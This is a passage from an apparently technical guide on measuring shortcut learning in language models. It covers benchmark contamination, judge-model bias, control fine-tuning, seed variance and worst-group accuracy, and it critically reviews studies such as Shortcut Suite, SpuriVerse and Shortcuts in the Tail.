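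The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tested whether models would refuse to answer questions about people who were not in their training data. It used the same mix of names for these people as for the known ones, so that a model couldn't base its refusals on the names. In the film example, a similar problem would arise if the favourable horror reviews were much shorter than the others.

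Film reviews are public, so they may already be in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for test items to get there, including scraped copies of the benchmark, blog posts that discuss its questions, and instruction-tuning datasets with similar questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other items from the same distribution. By that definition, every test whose training and test data come from one source is contaminated at the third level. Only copies and rewordings are a problem for a group test. It needs the third kind of overlap, because otherwise it would also measure a shift to a new domain.

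Copies can be very common. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models without instruction tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions. It did the same for 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1% and zero. A tester can run this check on any test set if the model's base version is public. A test set that passes may still be contaminated, because the check doesn't detect paraphrases.

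Rewording the test items doesn't solve the problem either. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 programming tasks that each required an arbitrary fact, and fine-tuned pairs of models so that each model in a pair saw the facts for a different half of the tasks. Seeing a task's fact in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, and by nearly the same amount, 3.2 to 10.3 points, on paraphrased ones. The safest test items are therefore reviews written after the base model's release.

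In a group test, contamination will mostly make a shortcut look weaker than it is, because a model that has memorized a review's verdict can give it without using the genre. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrects scores by counting every leaked item as wrong. That would be a mistake here if one group had more leaked items than the others, because the correction would lower that group's accuracy more. It is better to drop the leaked items and report how many are left in each group.

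### Grade the answers

When the answer is a single word or number, a simple rule can grade it. Some answers will still fit no label, for instance when the model calls a review mixed. The tester should count these as wrong and report the number in each group, because trouble with the answer format can look like a shortcut. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

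Open-ended answers need a human grader or a *judge model*, a second language model that grades the answers. Judge models have biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a preference for positive or negative sentiment as another known bias. If the model being tested summarized film reviews, a judge that preferred positive sentiment could give its summaries of favourable reviews better grades than its summaries of unfavourable ones.

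A biased judge is most harmful when it relies on the shortcut being tested. Suppose that fine-tuning on correct answers that contain irrelevant dates lowers a model's true accuracy from 60% to 50% and raises the share of its answers containing a date from 10% to 80%. If the judge wrongly accepted a quarter of the incorrect answers containing a date, measured accuracy would be 61% before fine-tuning and 60% after, so the 10-point drop would look like a 1-point drop.

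Telling the judge to ignore the attribute may not stop it from affecting the grades. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two models to grade only correctness and disregard writing style, but style still affected their grades, though only minimally in mathematics and programming. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judge models often rely on superficial cues without mentioning them, so the judge's explanations aren't a reliable check either.

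Adding a second judge may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models that found the larger, more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. It also cites evidence that panels of smaller judges from several vendors can reduce bias. The most direct safeguard is to remove the attribute from the answers before sending them to the judge. Where that isn't possible, the tester can submit the same answers with and without the attribute, count how many grades change, and have people grade a sample from each group.

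### Train a control

A *control* is a second copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned in the same way on data without the correlation. In the example, its training set has 500 reviews in each group, so the total and the balance of labels are unchanged.

| Group | Skewed training set | Accuracy | Control training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, romance | 950 | 97% | 500 | 94% |
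| Unfavourable, romance | 50 | 70% | 500 | 90% |
| Favourable, horror | 50 | 68% | 500 | 89% |
| Unfavourable, horror | 950 | 96% | 500 | 93% |

The average accuracy of the model with skewed training, weighted by the skewed proportions, is

$$0.475\times 97+0.025\times 70+0.025\times 68+0.475\times 96\approx 95.1\%$$

Its worst-group accuracy is 68%, on favourable horror reviews, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. The control scores 89% on the same 500 reviews, so 21 points of the failure are due to the correlation. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the two models' errors are independent, and probably less, since both will misclassify some of the same reviews. The control still misclassifies 11% of the group, perhaps because favourable horror reviews are hard to read or because the model already associated horror with bad reviews.

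The control uses the same pretrained model because of such associations. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Cognitive biases differ from shortcuts learned in fine-tuning, but a control built on another pretrained model could still bring in different associations.

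The pretrained model is not an adequate control, because fine-tuning teaches the task and the answer format as well as any spurious correlation. Singh compares two fine-tuned models for a similar reason. The statistic $K$ from Bell and colleagues compares against a reweighted model, so it depends on whether reweighting works. A control trained on uncorrelated data avoids this dependence.

The 21 points include the effect of scarcity, because the control was trained on ten times as many favourable horror reviews. Another control with 50 reviews in every group would help separate this effect from that of the spurious correlation. If it scored well above 68% on favourable horror despite its much smaller training set, scarcity alone couldn't explain the failure.

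### Repeat over seeds and report every group

The standard errors above account only for the choice of test reviews. Fine-tuning the same model with another random seed changes the order of the training data and the starting values of any added weights, which can change the accuracy considerably. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language tasks. For the three tasks it identifies as most variable, the reported variances correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points.

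Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each version of the training needs:

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, with a 90% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. Their three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that spread, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points needs about 40.

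By this formula, a difference of 21 points would need only one run of each version, but accuracy on a single group can vary more than the average. The same three Greek runs scored 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0% on the logic questions, a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much variation, even a 21-point difference needs seven runs of each version. In one case, changing the seed cut accuracy on logic questions whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other answers. A tester who ran only one seed could easily have mistaken the low score for evidence of a shortcut.

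The results should include each group's accuracy and size, and the spread over seeds. Figures that combine several groups can hide poor accuracy in one of them. Zhou and colleagues report combined figures of this kind, giving accuracy on texts with the concept and on texts without it, after balancing the labels. In the film example, the model with skewed training would score 83.5% on romances and 82% on horror. These scores look harmless because each one averages a majority group and a minority group.

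Their other measure, Bias@C, avoids this. For each label, it takes the accuracy with the concept minus the accuracy without it, then subtracts one label's result from the other's. With romance as the concept, this gives $(97-68)-(70-96)=55$ points for the model with skewed training and $(94-89)-(90-93)=8$ for the control. A model whose accuracy didn't depend on genre would score zero.

### Ways the test goes wrong

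| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Accuracy is near zero in every group, for the control as well |
| There is no control | The accuracies look normal, but nothing separates the effect of the correlation from the group's difficulty |
| The grader shares the shortcut | The same answer gets a better grade when the attribute is added |
| The test set keeps the training correlation | The minority groups have few test items, and the model with skewed training may beat the control |
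| The model has seen the test items | The base model can write them out, or accuracy drops on newly written items |
| The attribute labels are wrong | People move many minority items to another group when they check them |

A test set that keeps the training correlation can reverse the conclusion. If the film test set had the same proportions as the skewed training set, the model trained on skewed data would score 95.1% and the control 93.3%. The tester would conclude that the skewed data produced the better model.

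A model that scores near zero can look robust because its accuracy has no room to fall. On two of Shuieh and colleagues' instruction-following tasks, every model trained by SFT scored 0.000, whether 10% or 90% of the training data carried the spurious pattern. A training run without the pattern would have shown whether the models could do these tasks at all, but Shuieh and colleagues describe none.

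## Testing instruction-tuned models without further training

Many studies test a finished model without fine-tuning it. They prompt it with questions on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and they count the errors. This takes less compute than fine-tuning, and it works on models whose weights are private. The drawback is that the tester doesn't know what correlation, if any, the model learned. A tester who fine-tunes a model on skewed data knows exactly how strong the spurious correlation in that data was.

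*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortcuts of prompted models into *instinctive* ones, which come from the model's training, and *acquired* ones, which come from solved examples in the prompt. Only the acquired kind lets a tester control the correlation without training anything.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt's examples

In *in-context learning*, a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern for a new input. Its weights don't change. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a shortcut in such examples as follows:

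1. Write a prompt with four solved examples, such as film reviews with their verdicts.
2. Add a trigger to the end of every example that has one particular label, say "favourable". The trigger is a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
3. Add the same trigger to test reviews that have the other label, and measure how far accuracy falls.

Every example with the trigger has the same label, so the prompt contains no minority examples. The table shows results for Meta's OPT models, averaged over four datasets (two of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of offensive posts).

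| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on original test items | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Two controls make it likely that the shortcut caused these drops. Adding the trigger only to the examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test items changed accuracy by less than 4. The large drops appeared only when the trigger was in both places.

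Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted shortcuts. The table supports this for the largest model with the word trigger, but with the sentence trigger the four sizes differ by only 3.4 points. They also claim a size effect in information extraction. In that task, the model must extract a film director's name, and the trigger surrounds the director's name in the examples but an actor's name in the test item. The OPT results there show the opposite. With the word trigger, the drop was 15.6 points for the smallest model and 6.6 for the largest.

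With eight examples in the prompt, a trigger in one of them did more harm than a trigger in four. The model may be copying the label of whichever example looks most like the test item, which would be a different mechanism from learning a correlation over many examples.

OPT and GPT-2, the other model family in the study, are old and not instruction-tuned, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

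### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models for shortcuts they already had. Their benchmark, Shortcut Suite, mostly uses the MultiNLI task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. It compares accuracy on 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs with accuracy on six other sets:

| Shortcut | Test pairs |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | HANS pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first |
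| Subsequence | HANS pairs in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first |
| Constituent | HANS pairs in which the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first |
| Negation | MultiNLI pairs with an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", added to the second sentence |
| Position | MultiNLI pairs with a phrase such as "and red is red" added five times at the start or end of a sentence |
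| Style | MultiNLI pairs with the first sentence rewritten in biblical English |

The eight models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of Llama 2, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Each received four kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the question, and a *few-shot* prompt adds solved examples, here three from MultiNLI. Both also came in a *chain-of-thought* version, which adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the eight models, with the three HANS sets combined.

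| Prompt | MultiNLI | MultiNLI with negation added | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, second sentence doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.8% | 45.4% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Few-shot | 60.0% | 43.9% | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 62.7% | 51.3% | 73.6% | 57.2% |
| Few-shot, step by step | 63.8% | 51.8% | 81.8% | 46.4% |

A model that relies on overlap will do well when the second sentence follows from the first and badly when it doesn't. With zero-shot prompts, the gap between the two groups was about 25 points. Adding solved examples doubled it to about 50, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 16.

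Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models rely less on shortcuts. That fits the HANS results, though not for every model. It fits the negation results much less well, because most of the improvement there was at the task in general. Reasoning raised accuracy on the ordinary pairs almost as much as on the altered pairs, so the drop caused by the added negation only shrank from about 12 points to about 11.

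The negation drop is also an unreliable measure of a negation shortcut, because any irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% with the added negation, but it also fell to 67.4% on the position set, whose added phrases contain no negation. In sentiment analysis, the same kind of addition lowered the eight models' accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.0 points.

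A model that gives the same answer to almost every item can appear to be using an overlap shortcut. With a few-shot prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on HANS pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 0% on the rest. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI, where a third of the pairs have each label, so it was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything. A tester can catch this by checking how often the model gives each answer on ordinary items.

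The finding that larger models rely on shortcuts more comes from the Llama models and depends on the prompt. These are average accuracies on the three kinds of HANS pair where the second sentence doesn't follow:

| Llama 2 chat model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 56.0% | 40.7% |
| 13 billion | 16.3% | 24.3% | 57.7% |
| 70 billion | 43.1% | 2.8% | 46.6% |

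Accuracy falls steadily with size only in the few-shot column. Song and colleagues mention that this may be because larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples, including misleading links. The choice of examples matters. When Yuan and colleagues drew GPT-3.5-Turbo's examples from the shortcut datasets instead of MultiNLI, its accuracy on word-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first rose from 38.7% to 90.3%.

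Results for the newer Llama 3 models were mixed. With zero-shot prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model on word overlap but much worse on constituents (11.1% against 40.1%). All these models are now well out of date, and their training data may have included the public test items, so the size finding is weak evidence that a current large model would do worse than a small one.

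### Sentence structure and subject area

A shortcut can also be a grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If geography questions in the training data usually have the same pattern, a model might treat that pattern as a sign that the answer is a place. In their example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

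To control the correlation, they had to fine-tune. They took 21,606 facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, got its own grammatical template. The wording was deliberately vague, along the lines of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", so that no word would reveal the type of fact. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, and measured how often it completed the sentence correctly after changes to the wording:

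- **Synonym:** other words with the same meaning and grammar.
- **Antonym:** words that reverse the meaning but keep the grammar.
- **Disfluent:** random words with the same parts of speech.
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different grammatical pattern.

They also tested every version *cross-domain*, by putting a fact into the template of another type of fact. These are the accuracies for the instruction-tuned models:

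| Wording | 1B, own template | 1B, other template | 13B, own template | 13B, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Reversing a fact's meaning made almost no difference as long as it stayed in its own template, but moving it to another template roughly halved accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better on this test than the 1-billion-parameter model. In this setting, instruction-tuned models learned to use the form of the sentence and ignore its meaning.

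The experiment doesn't show that grammar alone was responsible, because accuracy was very low on the disfluent sentences, which keep the parts of speech. The wording is also vague. If Paris is described only as associated with something, the template is the only clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that uses that clue has learned what the training data required, and "France" isn't the only reasonable completion in another template.

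Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned, using templates from FlanV2, a public instruction-tuning dataset. Because they didn't know which templates each model had seen with which items, they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. On tweets labelled for sentiment, accuracy with synonym templates was 69% in-domain and 36% cross-domain for GPT-4o, and 85% and 48% for OLMo-2-7B. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

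This method partly guarantees its result, because a slightly reworded prompt will usually succeed or fail as the original did, whatever the reason. The drop therefore isn't good evidence of a link between grammar and subject. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on FlanV2. They also tested no reasoning models. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence, and it gives a practical reason to vary sentence structure within each subject when writing fine-tuning data.

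### Waterbirds without training

A tester can use Waterbirds directly on a model that reads images by asking whether each picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Setlur, Garg and colleagues did this in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each label. They ran similar tests on text datasets with a Llama 2 model. They also named the spurious attribute in the prompt and told the model to ignore it. In a separate test, they asked the model to identify the attribute. Each table cell shows worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

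| Dataset | Plain prompt | Told to ignore the attribute | Asked for the attribute itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 59.4% (92.0%) | 61.4% (92.6%) | 90.6% (96.3%) |
| CelebA | 77.7% (81.1%) | 86.7% (90.3%) | 95.0% (99.2%) |
| CivilComments | 59.3% (85.8%) | 52.8% (87.4%) | 86.7% (92.7%) |
| MultiNLI | 76.5% (84.8%) | 78.0% (80.6%) | 92.4% (96.2%) |

CLIP was not trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, but its worst-group accuracy was close to the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training on it. Presumably CLIP had already learned to associate waterbirds with water, since most photographs of them show water. Larger models didn't have a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

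Setlur and colleagues say that telling the model to ignore the attribute made no substantial difference, but their table shows a gain of 9 points on CelebA and a loss of 6 on CivilComments. (Unlike most papers, they used gender as the CelebA label and hair colour as the attribute.) The instruction did little on Waterbirds, which isn't surprising because CLIP doesn't follow instructions. The extra words only changed the description that it compared with the image. This result shouldn't be used to predict how chat models would respond.

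The last column is the most useful in practice. The models identified the spurious attribute far more reliably than they performed the task, so they can supply the group labels that methods like group DRO need. Setlur and colleagues trained classifiers with groups labelled this way and got results close to those with human labels.

### SpuriVerse

Waterbirds tests one correlation that its designers chose. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead searched for correlations that mislead current models on ordinary questions about images. They built the benchmark in five steps:

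1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o identified 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one including the misleading feature and one without it. For a question about the weather, one scene might have a person holding an umbrella in sunshine and the other the same person without the umbrella.
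4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
5. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate on the pictures without the feature.

This left 124 correlations, each with the original question and ten synthetic pictures containing the feature. The team tested 15 models on this set and compared their accuracy with their accuracy on randomly chosen questions from the same source benchmarks.

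| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The paper attributes the best score on the original questions, 35.0%, to a closed model, but its results table lists that score for the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best closed model was o4-mini, at 33.9%. On the synthetic pictures, the reasoning models o4-mini and o3, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, scored only about 3 points higher than GPT-4o.

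All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions, but these questions were chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong, and other models tend to make the same mistakes. The 124 correlations account for only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The real share is probably higher because the selection was strict, but the benchmark can't show how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use.

The 30-point threshold is also easy to pass by chance when each set has only ten pictures. If the feature has no effect and a model is right 60% of the time on both sets, it will still score at least 30 points higher on the pictures without the feature about one time in eight. With three models, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as one in three. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be due to chance.

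Warning the model helped more here than it did with CLIP. The prompt included a warning that the image might contain spurious features and an instruction to describe them, then answer without using them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised accuracy on the original questions to 25.0%. The two smaller open models gained about 14 points from the warning and nothing from step-by-step reasoning alone. The warning didn't name the feature, so a user could add the warning without knowing which shortcut to expect.

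Yang, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models with LoRA on some of the correlations and tested them on others. Each pair of figures gives accuracy first on unseen original questions, then on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, 81.2% | 41.6%, 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4%, 79.8% | 48.8%, 71.2% |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 45.6%, 81.4% | 59.2%, 66.5% |
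| Synthetic pictures with the feature | 78.4%, 67.2% | 80.0%, 56.8% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8%, 74.5% | 71.2%, 64.7% |

Training on the synthetic pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on correlations it had never seen, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Training on the same number of ordinary questions gave no improvement, so more data alone can't explain the gain. Each test set has only about 25 original questions, but the gain is too large for that to matter much.

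The team takes the drop in performance on ordinary questions as a sign that models normally depend on shortcuts. It seems at least as likely that the models learned a new shortcut. In every synthetic picture, the most noticeable feature suggests a wrong answer, so a model can learn to reject the obvious answer, which fails on ordinary questions. In the film example, this is like training only on favourable horror and unfavourable romance reviews. Mixing in ordinary questions makes that rule less useful, and it recovered about half of what both models had lost on those questions.

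### MM-SpuBench

*MM-SpuBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers nine types of misleading feature, including background, colour, relative size and viewing angle. It started from images that CLIP had misclassified. GPT-4V then wrote 2,400 multiple-choice questions about them. The questions describe the object by its surroundings, and the wrong answers are based on the misleading features. GPT-4V also had the highest zero-shot score, at 80.9%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 77.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.1%. Several small open models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Relative size and viewing angle were among the hardest types for most of the stronger models.

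These scores are hard to interpret because there is no matching set of questions without the misleading feature. A weak model may fail because it can't recognize an object from an odd angle, not because it relies on a shortcut. A score near 25% probably means a model can't do the task at all. GPT-4V wrote the questions, which may partly explain its lead.

### Interpreting a score without the training data

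The most convincing of these tests compare two versions of an item that differ only in the suspected attribute. If a model calls a sunny scene rainy only when someone in it holds an umbrella, the umbrella caused the error. Testers don't need to know the training data, but they must make sure the edit changes nothing else, which is hard with text, as the position set in Shortcut Suite shows. As a control, they can add a neutral phrase of the same length in the same place and subtract the effect of the extra words.

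A paired test can't show where the shortcut came from. The cause might be a correlation in the pretraining data, the instruction-tuning data or the examples in the prompt, and each would need a different remedy. If a model's training data is public, a tester can count how often the attribute occurs with each answer and check whether errors are more common where the correlation is stronger. This isn't possible for most commercial models, so a prompted test of one is evidence that the model is sensitive to the attribute, but it can't show whether rebalancing a dataset would have prevented the problem.

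Sensitivity to a correlated cue can be useful. Suppose it is raining in 90% of photographs of open umbrellas. A model that answers "rainy" whenever it sees an open umbrella will be right on 90% of these photographs and wrong on every exception. SpuriVerse's original questions consist of such exceptions. But in a blurred photograph, the umbrella may be the best evidence available, and a model that ignored it would do worse. Relying on the umbrella is a mistake when sunshine is plainly visible.

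The tester should therefore include both the usual cases and the exceptions, with the same questions and equally clear evidence for the right answer, and report accuracy on each. This recreates the groups of the original benchmarks, so the tester can compute worst-group accuracy again. SpuriVerse has too few pictures per correlation to measure worst-group accuracy reliably. It uses ten synthetic pictures to measure accuracy on each correlation, so the standard error can reach 16 points, and only the average over many correlations is reliable. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model can use a benchmark like SpuriVerse to find attributes that already mislead the model, then build a larger group test for the ones that matter to the task.

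## Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

A language model fine-tuned as a classifier most closely resembles the models in the original benchmarks. Its labels are fixed and the spurious attribute is in the input, so worst-group accuracy can be computed the same way. The main difference is that current models have had much more pretraining than BERT.

### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why pretrained models did better than older ones on test sets designed to break a shortcut, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the word-overlap test. They also fine-tuned models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide if two questions mean the same thing, and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs share their words but often differ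 in meaning. In one PAWS pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second is whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
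| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Pretraining and model size clearly helped on HANS but made little difference on PAWS.

Tu and colleagues attribute the gains on HANS to minority examples in the training data. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 are like the hard HANS pairs, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow from it. To test their explanation, they took the training pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed those with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The removed pairs far outnumber the 727, so the models had probably also learned from pairs that share most but not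 all of their words.

The same explanation can account for PAWS, because QQP has only 247 pairs of the relevant kind and the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with 11,990 PAWS examples it rose slowly to around 90%. The number of minority examples a model needs therefore depends on the shortcut.

Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when average validation accuracy levels off may therefore be too early for the minority groups. Group DRO needed early stopping on MultiNLI, but the two findings are compatible because group DRO can give rare examples a large weight from early in training.

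Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets at once. Adding related datasets raised BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed 228 minority pairs from QQP, PAWS accuracy dropped to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after removing 228 random pairs. The extra datasets seem to have helped the model learn from the few counterexamples it had. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) found that plain multi-task learning didn't consistently improve worst-group performance. A regularized version, which also trained on the pretraining objective using text from the task, beat Just Train Twice in fine-tuning pretrained models.

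These results come from older models, but they predict that pretraining alone won't keep newer models from learning a spurious correlation that every training example fits.

### Worst-group results for decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa are *encoder* models, which read the whole input in both directions. Llama, Qwen and most chat models are *decoder* models, which read from left to right and generate text. Many worst-group scores are available for encoders. On CivilComments, for example, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and reported worst-group scores of 69.2% with reweighting and 69.1% with group DRO. Both methods balanced only toxic against non-toxic comments. Adding an identity to the groups did not significantly improve the results.

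Comparable results for current decoder models are scarce, and there seem to be no comparisons of ERM with group DRO or reweighting on a Llama or Qwen classifier. GPT-2 did far worse than BERT on CivilComments, but it is too old to represent current decoders. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) reports worst-group performance for two larger decoders, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The two models had similar worst-group performance across data on gender, race, religion and sexuality, but this helps little in choosing a training method.

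The nearest match is a workshop paper by Sun and Troitskii (2026), *Shortcuts in the Tail*. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion) on CivilComments, MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. Their score is the accuracy on majority examples minus the accuracy on minority examples. This gap alone doesn't give worst-group accuracy. But if a test set has equally many majority and minority examples, the overall accuracy $A$ and the gap $G$ together give the accuracy on the minority examples:

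$$\text{acc}_{\text{min}}=A-\frac{G}{2}$$

This is an average over the minority groups, so the worst group can't score higher.

The formula is most revealing for an experiment with IMDB film reviews. Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker at the start of every negative training review and no positive one. Half the positive and half the negative test reviews had the marker. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model had about 51% accuracy and a gap of about 83 points, which works out at 92.5% on the majority examples and 9.5% on the minority ones. Before fine-tuning, the same model classified about 88% of these reviews correctly with almost no gap, so fine-tuning made it rely on the marker for a task it could already do.

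The training reviews still contained all their opinion words, so the marker was not strictly the only signal that fine-tuning could learn, although Sun and Troitskii describe it that way. The marker was easier to use and always correct in training. With no counterexamples, pretraining gave no protection, even to a model that was good at the task, which fits the prediction from the older work.

On the other four datasets, they reduced the gap without retraining. For each weight matrix, they took the change made by fine-tuning and split it into simple parts, ordered by size, using a singular value decomposition:

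$$\Delta W=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

They then kept only the largest parts and added them back to the original weights. Keeping 5% to 20% of the parts shrank the gap by 23% to 68%, depending on the model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. According to the abstract, the gap shrank by up to a factor of five, but a 68% reduction is closer to a factor of three.

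They suggest that the task is mostly in the large parts of the change and the shortcut in the small ones. Removing random parts or the largest ones worked worse on CivilComments, so size matters. But discarding most of the change also moves the model back towards its original weights, which could reduce the gap for that reason alone, and they acknowledge that their results don't separate these explanations. The claim that the method needs no group labels is also too strong, because they chose how many parts to keep by looking for the smallest gap, which takes group labels to measure.

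### One irrelevant token

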